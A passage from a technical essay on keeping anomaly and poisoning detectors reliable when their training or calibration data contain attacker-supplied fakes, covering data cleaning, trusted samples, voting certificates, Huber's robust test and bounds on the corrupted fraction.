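The worst-case detector lets more attacks through because its designer doesn't know which training samples are fake. A defender can instead try to find the fakes first. In the coin example, a defender who knew which 200 of the 1,200 training symbols were fake could delete them and run Gutman's test on the other 1,000 without widening the acceptance region. The defender pays to find the fakes only once, but a wider region lets attacks through for as long as the detector runs.

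### Deleting the inputs that look most suspicious

The easiest way to clean a calibration set is to delete the inputs with the highest scores, since a reasonable model gives outliers high scores. Bashari and colleagues call this Naive-Trim. It raises the false-positive rate because it also deletes some legitimate inputs with high scores, and the threshold depends on those inputs.

The earlier set has 950 legitimate inputs and 50 strays, with 30 of the strays among the 50 highest scores. At φ = 5%, the false-positive rate without cleaning is about 2.1%. Deleting the top 50 removes 30 strays but also 20 legitimate inputs, and the threshold moves to the 47th highest remaining score. If the 20 surviving strays score below this threshold, it is the 67th highest of the original legitimate scores, and the false-positive rate is 67/951, or 7.0%.

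Label-Trim avoids this by having a person check the highest-scoring inputs and deleting only the confirmed outliers. In the example, the person labels 50 inputs and identifies the 30 outliers. The 20 legitimate inputs stay in the training data, and the false-positive rate is 48/951, or 5.0%.

The table shows averages over the six image sets from the previous section, with φ = 1%. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the number of detections relative to an uncleaned calibration set.

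| Strays in the calibration set | Naive-Trim | Label-Trim, 50 labels | Fully clean set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7%; 1.66 times | 1.0%; 1.17 times | 1.0%; 1.17 times |
| 3% | 2.7%; 2.79 times | 1.0%; 1.52 times | 1.0%; 1.55 times |
| 5% | 3.6%; 4.16 times | 0.8%; 1.79 times | 0.9%; 1.96 times |

Naive-Trim flagged more legitimate images than the limit allowed, even though it was given the exact share of outliers. Only because of these extra false alarms did it detect more outliers than a fully clean training set allows.

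Bashari and colleagues prove that Label-Trim keeps the false-positive rate at φ, apart from a small correction, if the strays it leaves behind do not score lower than legitimate inputs. The proof also requires that the number of labels be at most a fraction φ of the calibration set's size. With 3,000 calibration images and φ = 1%, the limit is 30 labels, so the proof does not cover the results with 50 labels.

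Using the same 50 labels on randomly chosen inputs and calibrating only on the clean ones worked much worse. With 50 clean inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so a detector with a 1% limit can never flag anything.

Checking the top scores also works against an attacker who adds 50 fakes that outscore every legitimate input. The defender checks all 50, and deleting them restores the 5% rate. But if the attacker adds 100 such fakes and the defender can label only 50 inputs, 50 fakes remain, which is enough to blind the detector again.

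The labels must also be right. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the fakes that were correctly labelled and differed from a genuine image only by small pixel changes.

### Filters that learn from verified examples

Han and colleagues built a filter for fakes of this kind that needs very few verified images. In their main experiments, an attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 so that a classifier trained on them will mislabel one chosen picture. The defender has 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two known fakes. For each remaining training image, a network trained on a different image collection measures how similar it is to each of these 22. The filter computes the share of fakes among the 22, weighted by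 similarity, and deletes the training image if that share is at least half.

On average the filter found at least 480 of the 500 fakes, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. It also deleted roughly 270 to 510 clean images, 35% to 51% of everything it removed. When the verified clean images were spread unevenly across the classes, it deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. On a dataset with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 fakes.

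Losing 1% of the clean images does little harm to a classifier, but it could matter in a calibration set, because the inputs a filter wrongly deletes are probably not a random sample. If they are the 1% of legitimate inputs with the highest scores, a detector calibrated on the rest with φ = 1% has a false-positive rate of almost 2%.

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive bound for a filter that removes backdoored training images. In a backdoor attack, the attacker stamps a small mark on some training images so that the trained classifier gives any marked image a label of the attacker's choice. The filter trains a preliminary classifier on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image, and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. They change less for marked images because the mark dominates the prediction, so the filter deletes images whose probabilities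 change less than a threshold, which is set using 100 clean images that the attacker cannot access.

At the 5% setting, the theorem limits the share of clean images wrongly deleted to 5% plus 1/101, or about 6%. In tests on four image collections, the measured share ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%. The choice of 100 clean images typically moves this share by only two or three percentage points, so chance does not explain the highest figures. The share may exceed the limit because the proof assumes that clean images behave alike in both groups, but the preliminary classifier has trained on the images under inspection and not on the 100 clean ones. Its predictions may therefore be steadier on the inspected images, even when they are clean.

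Filters without any verified examples have trouble detecting when a data set contains no fakes. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ranks pairs of images and captions by signs of coordinated influence, such as an unusual phrase that recurs with very different pictures. Over 19 attacks, its filter deleted an average of 98.4% of the fakes and 5.4% of the clean pairs. But when there were no fakes, it still deleted 5% to 10% of the pairs in single-source data sets and 20% of those in a mixed one. One attack succeeded 94% of the time even though the filter found 91% of the fakes.

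Such a filter cannot be reliable against every attacker, as the two look-alike worlds show. The training set has 700 ones and 500 zeros in both worlds, so a filter that uses only the training set must do the same thing in both. Deleting 200 zeros recovers the true share of 70% ones in world 1. In world 2, where the normal source emits 50% ones, the same deletion raises the share of ones from 58% to 70%, further from the truth.

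### How much a small trusted sample can settle

A defender can tell the two worlds apart with surprisingly few trusted symbols, meaning symbols from the normal source that the attacker could not touch. With 100 of them, the defender can conclude world 1 if more than 60 are ones and world 2 otherwise. This rule is wrong 2.1% of the time in world 1 and 1.8% of the time in world 2. About 70 trusted symbols are enough to keep both error rates under 5%, even if the untrusted training set has a million symbols.

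The number needed depends on how close the sources are. As Vallinayagam and colleagues recall, the classical result is that it is of the order of $1/H^2$, where H is the Hellinger distance:

$$H^2(P,Q)=\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2 .$$

*Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) gives the inequality TV² ≤ H² ≤ 2TV, so a sample of the order of 1/TV² is always enough. In the coin example, TV² is 0.040, H² is 0.042, and 1/TV² is 25. The defender needs about three times that many symbols, 70, because of the 5% error limits. If the two coins were a tenth as far apart, the defender would need about a hundred times as many symbols.

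It takes fewer trusted inputs to learn whether legitimate data ever contain a particular kind of input. If the normal source produced that kind 5% of the time, 59 trusted inputs would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The number needed scales with 1/H², and H² here is close to TV rather than TV², so far fewer than 1/TV² = 400 inputs are enough.

A defender who must keep false positives rare needs a larger sample, because mistaking world 2 for world 1 means flagging legitimate data. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) derives the required sample size, up to a constant factor, when the limits on the two errors differ. The defender in the coin example needs about 140 trusted symbols to be wrong at most 0.1% of the time in world 2 and at most 5% of the time in world 1.

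With enough trusted coin tosses, the defender could also throw away the untrusted ones. Untrusted data become more useful when the normal source is too complicated for a small sample to describe. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies this case, which it calls semi-verified learning, and allows more than half of the large data set to be fake. An algorithm first produces a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and then uses the trusted points to choose among them. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), this can work with far fewer trusted points than the data have dimensions. But earlier algorithms listed only rough answers, so the final answer was rough too, and the best achievable accuracy is still unknown. Bashari and colleagues leave open the similar problem of how a detector's designer could use a small clean calibration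 set to clean a larger contaminated one without losing the false-positive guarantee.

A trusted sample can also help a defender decide whether to accept an outside batch of data. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) tests a whole batch for contamination. In simulations with batches of 100 points and a contamination level of 30%, the tests detected contamination well even with very small calibration sets, and larger batches made them more powerful.

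All of this depends on the trusted sample being clean. Han and colleagues describe earlier experiments on five defences that each relied on a set of supposedly clean images. The defences' performance collapsed when less than 1% of that set was fake, and one did worse than random guessing with a single fake among 100 images.

### Halting updates when false positives rise

Trusted data can also protect a detector that keeps learning while in use. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a simple detector of attacks on web servers. It represents each request as a point, computes the average of recent points, and flags any request further than a fixed radius from that average. An attacker can send requests that fall just inside the radius, each of which pulls the average a little towards the attack they want accepted.

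An attacker who supplied all the new data could move the average any distance. Each fake request moves it by 1/n of the radius, where n is the number of points the detector remembers. When the attacker controls only a share α of the traffic, legitimate requests pull the average back. But as the average moves, some legitimate requests fall outside the radius and the detector stops learning from them, so the attacker's share of the accepted data grows.

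Kloft and Laskov therefore have the defender measure the false-positive rate and, if it exceeds a limit φ, stop the updates and reload a safe earlier state. They prove that the attacker's expected progress, measured in radii, then never exceeds

$$\frac{\alpha+\varphi(1-\alpha)}{(1-\alpha)(1-\varphi)},$$

however long it continues and whatever it sends. For small φ this is close to α/(1 − α), the number of fakes per genuine request, which is also the total variation distance up to which an additive attacker can make two sources indistinguishable. An attack that lies further outside the radius than this will, on average, stay there.

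The theory was tested on 2,950 legitimate requests recorded at a research institute and on 20 types of attack. The attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. With φ near zero, the formula implies that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of an attack on Microsoft's web server, for which the predicted share was 15.2%, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

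Monitoring the false-positive rate works here because the radius is fixed, so an acceptance region that moves towards the attack moves away from some legitimate requests. It would not catch an attacker who adds high-scoring fakes to a calibration set, since those lower the false-positive rate. The defender also needs many held-out requests that are known to be legitimate. Kloft and Laskov suggest halting at a rate of 0.5%, but their held-out set has 500 requests, so two or three false alarms determine whether to halt. They recommend collecting traffic for a day or so before each update to get a better estimate, which helps only if the defender can tell which of that traffic is legitimate.

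### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A defender can also limit what each fake is able to affect, without looking for the fakes at all. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, do this for image classifiers. For each image, their system returns a set of labels that should include the right one with a chosen probability, here 90%. Leaving out the right label corresponds to a false positive in a detector, which fails to call a legitimate input "normal". The method works as follows:

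1. The defender splits the training images into, say, 100 parts, using a number computed from each image, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding or deleting one image therefore cannot move any other image to a different part.
2. It trains a separate classifier on each part. A label's score for a new image depends on the share of classifiers that vote for it.
3. It splits the calibration images in the same way and sets a threshold on each part, which gives one set of labels per part.
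4. It returns the labels that appear in enough of these sets.

With 22 calibration parts and a 90% target, a label must appear in at least 18 sets. If each set includes the right label with probability 90%, independently of the others, fewer than 18 do so only 6% of the time. (The sets all judge the same image, so they are not really independent, but the measured rate on clean data was 90.2%.)

Each change to the calibration images affects one part. If all 22 sets contain a label, an attacker who makes four changes can remove it from at most four of them, leaving at least the 18 it needs. The defender can therefore compute how many changes the answer for a given image is sure to survive, and this number is the certificate. Inserting or deleting an image, or changing its label, counts as one change, and altering its pixels counts as two.

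| What the attacker changes | Number of changes | Answers certain not to lose a label | Average labels per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration data | 4 of 1,000 | 93% | 0.94 |
| Training data | 4 of 50,000 | 34% | 3.18 |
| Both | 3 in each | 31% | 3.41 |

Adding labels is harder for the attacker than removing them. With 15 calibration images changed, 87% of the answers were guaranteed not to gain a label.

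The main drawback is lower accuracy. Each of the 100 classifiers is trained on only about 500 images, and the average answer grows to include more than three of the ten possible labels. Computing the certificates takes about a minute at most.

These certificates guarantee that particular answers will not lose or gain a label, but not that 90% of answers will contain the right label when the data are corrupted. Scholten and Günnemann prove that rate only for clean data. Combining the two results gives a cruder limit on the error rate. Under attack, an answer can lack the right label either because it would have lacked it anyway, which happens about 10% of the time, or because it had no certificate. The limit is therefore about 17% with four changed calibration images, and about 76% with four changed training images, which is hardly useful.

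The certificates are also stated as a number of samples, whereas α is a share of the data. Four corrupted images in a training set of 50,000 give α = 0.008%. More data allow more parts, but each calibration part needs at least 1/φ − 1 samples before its threshold can flag anything. That is 9 samples for φ = 10% and 199 for φ = 0.5%. An attacker whose share of the calibration set is about as large as φ can therefore put a fake in every part. Voting is a good defence against a few fakes, but not against an attacker who controls 5% of the data when the false-positive limit is 1%.

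### What deletion cannot restore

A worst-case designer can object to all of these methods that a filter makes its own errors, and unless those errors are limited even under attack, the errors of a detector trained on the filtered data aren't either. Han and colleagues, for example, claim no protection against an attacker who knows the verified images, and suggest that an attacker could also evade their filter by making the fakes less alike. Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew how their filter worked. In one case, giving the fakes two alternative wordings cut the share of fakes the filter found from 100% to 13%, and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

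A filter that deleted every fake and nothing else would solve the problem if the attacker could only add samples, because the remaining data would be a fair sample from the normal source. But it would not restore genuine samples that the attacker had replaced.

In the calibration example with replacement, the attacker swaps the 50 highest of 1,000 genuine scores for low ones, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%. Perfect cleaning would delete all 50 fakes and leave 950 genuine scores. The new threshold would be the 47th highest of these, which was the 97th highest of the original 1,000, so the false-positive rate would be 9.7%, only 0.3 percentage points lower than without cleaning. Label-Trim would not find the fakes, because it checks only the highest scores.

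The same bias limits how well a defender can tell sources apart. Suppose X emits 70% ones and the attacker replaces 400 of the 700 ones in a sample of 1,000. After the defender deletes the 400 fakes, 300 ones and 300 zeros remain. A source with 30% ones would leave the same remainder if the attacker replaced 400 of its 700 zeros. In general, two sources can leave identical remainders when their total variation distance is at most α, the fraction of the sample the attacker can replace. Without cleaning, the attacker can make sources indistinguishable up to a distance of 2α. Identifying the fakes perfectly therefore doubles the blinding level, the fraction the attacker must replace to make two sources indistinguishable, from 0.2 to 0.4 in this example, but does not remove it. The defender still has to widen the acceptance region to allow for genuine samples that might be missing.

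A fresh trusted sample can replace some of what the attacker removed. If the attacker has removed every example of a kind of file that makes up 5% of legitimate files, a sample of 59 trusted files will probably contain at least one. But to restore a strict threshold, the sample has to include the rare high scores that the attacker removed. With φ = 0.5%, the defender needs at least 199 trusted inputs before the detector can flag anything, and with that many, the defender may as well calibrate on them alone.

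Cleaning the training data avoids the drawbacks of a worst-case guarantee when the attacker can add samples but not remove genuine ones, and the defender can identify the fakes using information the attacker does not control. A bank may nearly meet both conditions. Fraudsters can add payments to its records but not delete other people's, and the bank can call customers to check the 50 most suspicious payments. A malware vendor that takes its labels from antivirus engines is in a worse position, since Yang and colleagues showed that attackers can manipulate those labels too.

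## What happens when the corrupted fraction is not known

Barni and Tondi's formula for the acceptance region contains α, and they assume the defender knows it. A real defender has to guess α and may guess too high or too low.

Suppose 700 of 1,200 training samples are ones and the defender suspects that at most 10% of the samples, or 120, are fake. The detector then accepts a long sequence if its share of ones is between 0.537 and 0.648.

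If the normal source emits 50% ones and the attacker added 200 ones, legitimate data lie outside that interval. With 1,000 test symbols and a 5% false-positive limit, the two-proportion test flags about 36% of legitimate sequences. With ten times as much training and test data, it flags more than 99.999% of them. The rate is lower with less data because the test's larger allowance for sampling error offsets part of the mistake.

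| Suspected fakes | Assumed α | Accepted shares of ones, long sequences | Legitimate data with 50% ones | Attack data with 45% ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.10 | 0.537 to 0.648 | flagged | flagged |
| 200 | 1/6 | 0.500 to 0.700 | accepted | flagged |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.444 to 0.778 | accepted | accepted |

A bound that is too high preserves the false-positive guarantee but makes the detector miss more attacks. This loss can be small when the detector sees long sequences. Suppose the normal source emits 70% ones, the attacker's data contain 30% ones, and the attacker controls 5% of a very long training set. The formula for the false-negative exponent implies that a defender who assumes 15% needs 1.3 times as many test symbols as one who correctly assumes 5%. The factor rises to 1.9 for an assumed 25% and 5.7 for an assumed 40%.

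Overestimating the corrupted fraction can make a detector that judges one input at a time useless. In the earlier calibration example, a defender who assumes that an attacker replaced 5% of the inputs can never flag anything, even if none were replaced.

### Huber's clipped test

Statisticians first worked out how to test under bounded corruption for a different problem, in which the tester knows both sources and some of the test samples are corrupted. The ordinary test multiplies the samples' likelihood ratios $P_Y(x_i)/P_X(x_i)$ and flags the sequence if the product is large. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single ratio equal or close to zero or infinity can upset the whole product. If Y can emit a symbol that X never emits, one corrupted sample with that symbol outweighs a million samples that point to X. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio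 tests* (2024) describes the same weakness in Wald's sequential test, which computes this product as the samples arrive.

Huber's remedy is to clip each ratio at two fixed numbers, c′ below 1 and c″ above it:

$$T'=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(c',\ \min\left(c'',\ \frac{P_Y(x_i)}{P_X(x_i)}\right)\right).$$

The right clipping points depend on the two sources and on α. Huber proved that, with these points, no other test has a better worst case. The proof uses a least favourable pair, made up of one corrupted version of X and one corrupted version of Y that are as hard to tell apart as α allows. The clipped test is the ordinary likelihood ratio test between these two distributions, and its error rates are no higher under any other permitted corruption.

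For example, suppose X produces 70% ones and Y produces 30%, and the adversary can shift each distribution by up to 0.1 in total variation distance. The least favourable pair then has 60% and 40% ones. A zero is 2.33 times as likely under Y as under X, but the clipped test uses a ratio of only 1.5.

Clipping limits how much any one test sample can contribute, but it doesn't solve the problem of corrupted training data. A poisoned training set gives the defender the wrong $P_X$, which makes every ratio wrong. Whether the test samples or the training data are corrupted, the defender has to supply α and prepare for the hardest pair of distributions it permits.

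### How much a small error in α can matter

Vallinayagam and colleagues studied how the corrupted fraction α affects the number of test samples needed in Huber's problem to bring the sum of the two worst-case error probabilities below one tenth. If the defender knows only that α lies in some range, the best test is the one for the top of the range, because an adversary with a larger share can do everything that one with a smaller share can. Not knowing α therefore raises the required sample size from the number needed at the true value to the number needed at the top of the range.

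That difference can be enormous even when the range is narrow. Their example has three symbols, here called a, b and c, and a small number s:

| Symbol | Probability under X | Probability under Y |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 − 10s | 1/2 |
| b | 1/2 + 8s | 1/2 |
| c | 2s | 0 |

Only X produces c, so without corruption a single c identifies the source as X. The small differences in a and b are much weaker evidence. An adversary who may shift each distribution by s can remove half of the c's from X's data and add the same number to Y's. Both sources then produce c with probability s, so c no longer helps to distinguish them and the tester has to rely on a and b. If the adversary can shift each distribution by only slightly less than s, X still produces c a little more often than Y.

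The detector needs on the order of 1/H² samples, where H is the Hellinger distance between the least favourable distributions. When s is one in a million, 1/H² is about 500,000 for clean data, 99 million if α is 0.9 in a million, and 15.6 billion if α is one in a million. Here, overestimating α by about a tenth multiplies the number of samples needed by more than 150. More generally, when α rises from $s-s^{1+t}$ to s, for some t between 0 and 1/2, the number needed rises from the order of $1/s^{1+2t}$ to $1/s^2$. As s shrinks, the relative error in α goes to zero, but the ratio of the sample sizes grows as a power of 1/s.

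Underestimating the corrupted fraction can make the test useless. With the same numbers, a test designed for 0.9 in a million allows for 0.9 c's per million symbols in Y's corrupted data, which actually contain one. The test counts each c in favour of X, and the small surplus of c's outweighs the even smaller genuine evidence in a and b. As the sequence grows, the test attributes Y's data to X with probability approaching one.

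These numbers are extreme. With s at one in a thousand, an overestimate of about a tenth raises 1/H² only from 13,200 to 15,600, and an underestimate of the same size does not break the test. Vallinayagam and colleagues also proved that, in general, if α is at most a quarter of the total variation distance (TV), the requirement lies between the orders of 1/TV and 1/TV², so a jump is at most quadratic. Corruption below H²/9, with H measured between the clean sources, changes the requirement by no more than a constant factor. For coins with 70% and 50% ones, this covers any α up to about 0.47%.

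The theorems assume known sources and corrupted test data, so they don't apply directly to a poisoned training set. But the jump still occurs, as a calculation with the same three symbols shows. Let X be the normal source and Y the attacker's, with s again at one in a million, and suppose the training set is so long that its symbol shares are exact. If the defender assumes that at most 1.8 in a million training samples are fake additions, at least 0.2 c's per million must be genuine. A legitimate sequence of 15 million symbols then contains a c with 95% probability, so the defender can flag any sequence of that length without one, which catches all of the attacker's data. If the defender assumes 2 in a million, all the c's might be fake. Even if the training set is clean, the defender then needs about 33 billion test symbols to bring both errors down to 5%.

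The same failure occurs here. Suppose the normal source never emits the symbol c, and the attacker adds c's until they make up 2 in a million of the training symbols. A defender who assumes a corrupted fraction of 1.8 in a million flags every legitimate sequence of 15 million symbols.

No such jump occurs with only two symbols. In the coin examples, the required amount of test data rises steadily with α until α nears the blinding level. The danger comes from rare symbols that carry most of the evidence, and real data contain many rare kinds of input.

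### Estimating the normal source without knowing α

Instead of guessing the corrupted fraction, a defender might try to infer from the training data how far to trust them. Statisticians have studied this problem for confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value with probability at least 95%. A detector needs something similar because its acceptance region depends on which normal sources could have produced the training set.

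Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, constructed intervals for a mean that remain valid under corruption and at any time the user chooses to stop collecting data. Their method requires α, and they did not know whether a method could do without it. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, settled the question for the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, when an adversary replaces each sample with probability α by a draw from a distribution of its choice. If the statistician knows α, the shortest valid interval has a length of the order of

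$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\alpha .$$

If the statistician knows only that α is at most 5%, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}} .$$

The second expression is much larger even when the data are clean. With 10,000 clean samples, the textbook interval is 0.039 long, while Luo and Gao's interval, which allows for up to 5% corruption, is about 1.24 long. With a million clean samples, the textbook interval shrinks to 0.0039, but theirs shrinks only to about 0.90. The constants in their formula are generous, but they also proved that no method can improve on the logarithmic rate.

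A good point estimate is nevertheless easy to find. The sample median can be computed without knowing α, and its error is of the order of 1/√n + α whatever α is. But the statistician cannot report the size of that error, because it depends on α. In the coin example, 58.3% is a reasonable estimate of the share of ones in the normal source, but the training set doesn't show how wide a range to put around it.

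How much longer the interval must be when the corrupted fraction is unknown depends on how well corruption can disguise one distribution as another. Luo and Gao show this with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal. A Laplace distribution with a slightly shifted centre, plus 5% of suitable fakes, is exactly a Laplace distribution with the original centre. The shift can be as large as ln(20/19), about 0.051, so a valid interval must be at least that long even with an infinite supply of clean data. For the normal distribution, the same construction would need a negative number of fakes far out in one tail. The adversary can imitate the shift only as far out as the sample is likely to reach, so the interval still shrinks as the sample grows, though very slowly.

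The case closest to a detector's training set is a sequence of zeros and ones. In *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) consider data with 90% zeros and 10% ones. The data could come from a clean source that emits 10% ones, or from a source that emits only zeros if 10% of the data are fake and all the fakes are ones. If the statistician can't rule out 10% corruption, any valid interval for the source's proportion of ones has to include both 0 and 0.1, however long the sequence.

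Barni and Tondi's defender has to learn the share of ones from the training set, so this example applies the two-worlds argument to estimating a symbol's frequency. It also shows why their detector has to use the upper bound on α. When the share is well away from zero and one, clean data cannot narrow the range of possible values of α, because they look just like corrupted data from another source.

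Cho and colleagues found an exception for symbols that are rare or absent. An attacker who can only add fake samples cannot hide genuine 1s, so a sequence without any 1s must come from a source that rarely emits them. If α is below one half, 1,000 straight zeros imply, with 95% confidence, that the source's share of 1s is at most about 1.5%. A defender can therefore call a symbol unusual because it is missing from the training set, without knowing α precisely. The exception fails if the attacker can replace samples, because the attacker may have removed the symbol.

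The next table gives the optimal lengths in several settings, up to constant factors. In the right-hand column, the statistician knows only a fixed upper bound on α.

| What the statistician estimates | α known | α unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a normal distribution | $1/\sqrt n+\alpha$ | $1/\sqrt{\log n}+1/\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ |
| Centre of a Laplace distribution | $1/\sqrt n+\alpha$ | does not shrink |
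| Share of ones, away from 0 and 1 | $1/\sqrt n+\alpha$ | does not shrink |
| Mean in the two-groups model | $1/\sqrt n+\alpha/\sqrt L$ | $n^{-1/4}+\sqrt{\alpha/L}$ |
| Mean in d dimensions | $\sqrt{d/n}+\alpha$ | $1/\sqrt{\log(n/d)}+1/\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ |

Here L is log(enα²), or 1 if that is larger.

The two-groups model restricts the adversary. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) distinguishes corruption in sourcing, when someone gathers the objects, from corruption in measurement, when an instrument records them. In its model, the wrong objects may get in, but the instrument adds the same known noise to every reading. If the data are clean but α is unknown, matching the precision that 1,000 samples give with α known takes on the order of a million samples, whereas under unrestricted corruption the number would be exponential.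 The statistician has to commit to the two-groups assumption in advance, because no interval that remains valid under unrestricted corruption can be as short as the two-groups interval when that assumption holds.

*Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) also does not require knowing α, in a regression where the corruption affects only the noise. Missing data can cause the same problem as fake data. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) finds an exponential penalty when the statistician can't rule out that values are missing for reasons related to what they would have been, even if a constant share is in fact missing purely at random.

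In high dimensions, computation is also an obstacle. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, found the optimal size of a confidence region for a mean with d coordinates, but their construction is computationally infeasible. They also give an algorithm that adds a term of order 1/√k to the region's diameter and uses roughly $d^k$ samples and steps, up to a constant in the exponent. Halving that term means quadrupling k, which raises the number of samples and steps from roughly $d^k$ to $d^{4k}$. They proved that a broad class of algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, cannot do much better. Fast algorithms can, however, estimate the mean itself well without knowing α.

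All of these methods still require some upper bound on α, and a tighter bound can help a great deal. Luo and Gao show that for the normal mean, not knowing α does no harm if the bound is of the order of 1/√n, which is about 1% for 10,000 samples. In the coin example, a 1% bound on 1,200 training samples widens the range of possible shares by only 0.01, while sampling error is about 0.028 in each direction. Much of this benefit is lost if the adversary can remove probability as well as add it. A fixed bound such as 5% then leaves the interval for the normal mean at a constant length as the sample grows, and no method does better than planning for the full 5%.

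### Where a bound could come from

The defender cannot determine an upper bound on α from the training set alone, and has to derive it from how the data were collected. One way is to limit who can write to the set. If 95% of the samples come from machines that the attacker cannot reach, α is at most 5%, whatever the other samples contain. The earlier figure of 6.5% for Wikipedia is a bound of this kind.

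To rely on such a limit, the defender must show that the protected channel was secure for the whole collection period. A digital signature proves that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but not that it was genuine when signed. The defender also needs a record of deletions to rule out replacement. Under Wang and colleagues' distinction, a laboratory that controls its instruments but buys its specimens has secured only the measurement stage. This limits what the fakes can look like but not how many there are.

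The defender can also audit a random sample of the training data. If 59 samples contain no fakes, the defender can be 95% confident that α is below 5%. Finding five fakes among 100 gives an upper limit of about 10%. The detector's guarantee fails whenever the audit is misleading, and a 5% chance of that is far too large when the false-positive limit is 0.1%. Reducing the chance to 0.1% takes 135 samples with no fakes.

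The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fake. In the study of image poisoning mentioned earlier, professional annotators missed more than 86% of fakes with small pixel changes. If an auditor misses 86% of the fakes, 59 apparently clean samples only show that α is below about 36%. An audit also cannot detect whether the attacker removed genuine samples. If the auditor can certify samples as genuine, the defender gets a small set of trusted data. This set may be more useful than the bound, because the defender can use it to distinguish the two coin worlds without estimating α.

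The defender can also cap the number of samples from each contributor. With 100,000 training samples and a cap of 100 per account, an attacker with 50 accounts controls at most 5% of the set. The defender must then work out how many accounts an attacker could get. If accounts are free, the cap achieves little, since 200 accounts would give the attacker 20%. A cap per paid licence or verified business address is easier to justify. But it may make the training set less representative of normal data if large legitimate contributors send different kinds of files from small ones.

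A cap has a further advantage if the defender keeps each contributor's samples together. An honest contributor who sends 100 symbols from a source with 50% ones will almost always send between 35 and 65 ones, so an account that sends 100 ones stands out. Cho and colleagues' general result shows that, with m symbols per contributor, the optimal interval for the share of ones shrinks as m grows, even when α is unknown. Once m is large, the interval's length falls roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

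This works only if fake contributors cannot affect the records of honest ones. Cho and colleagues also studied a network in which each corrupted member can falsify all of its links, including those to honest members. In that network, the optimal interval does not get shorter as α falls. A bank that learns from transfers between accounts faces a similar problem, because a fraudster's payments also appear in the recipients' histories.

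## Whether a weaker promise would cost less

Even with a sound bound on α, the strictness of the guarantee still limits how well the defender can do, because false positives must stay at or below φ for every normal source and every permitted corruption. A defender could accept a weaker guarantee, such as one that requires only a low overall error rate, lets the detector withhold a verdict, or requires only a low weighted sum of the two errors.

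### The same limits in learning theory

Learning theorists have studied how much error an adversary can force when false positives are treated like any other error. The classifier learns from examples labelled legitimate or malicious, and tries to match an unknown rule that gives the correct labels. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) assume that each example is genuine with probability 1 − α, and that otherwise the adversary chooses it freely. They prove that, for almost any class of rules, no learner can guarantee that both error rates stay below α/(1 − α).

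Their proof uses look-alike worlds, which give the learner the same training data. Suppose α is 10%, so 900 of every 1,000 examples labelled legitimate are genuine, and there are two kinds of installation program, u and w. In the u-world u is legitimate and w is malicious, and in the w-world the reverse is true. The 900 genuine examples in the u-world are 100 u's and 800 ordinary programs, and the adversary supplies 100 w's. In the w-world the w's are genuine and the adversary supplies the u's. The adversary corrupts the examples labelled malicious in the same way, so in both worlds the learner receives 100 of each installer under each label.

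| What the classifier does | False positives, misses in the u-world | False positives, misses in the w-world |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts u, flags w | 0%, 0% | 11.1%, 11.1% |
| Accepts w, flags u | 11.1%, 11.1% | 0%, 0% |
| Accepts both | 0%, 11.1% | 0%, 11.1% |
| Flags both | 11.1%, 0% | 11.1%, 0% |
| Flags each with probability ½ | 5.6%, 5.6% | 5.6%, 5.6% |

Every deterministic choice leads to an error rate of 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%, in at least one world. The total variation distance between the legitimate data in the two worlds is also 0.1/0.9. An additive attacker can hide a source from Barni and Tondi's detector up to this distance.

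More data cannot lower this limit, and even approaching it takes a lot of data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, once the corrupted fraction is close to the maximum that the desired accuracy allows, halving the gap between the two roughly quadruples the number of examples needed.

Kearns and Li's learner has labelled examples of attacks, which Barni and Tondi's detector lacks. Without them, a much smaller α does the same damage. Suppose there are eleven kinds of installer. Ten are legitimate, each making up 1% of legitimate files, and all attacks are of the eleventh kind. The adversary adds files of the eleventh kind to the legitimate examples until they make up just under 1% of the total, which makes all eleven kinds equally common. A detector with a 1% limit on false positives can then flag only one kind, and if it picks at random, it catches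 the attacks one time in eleven. With a 5% limit, it can flag five kinds.

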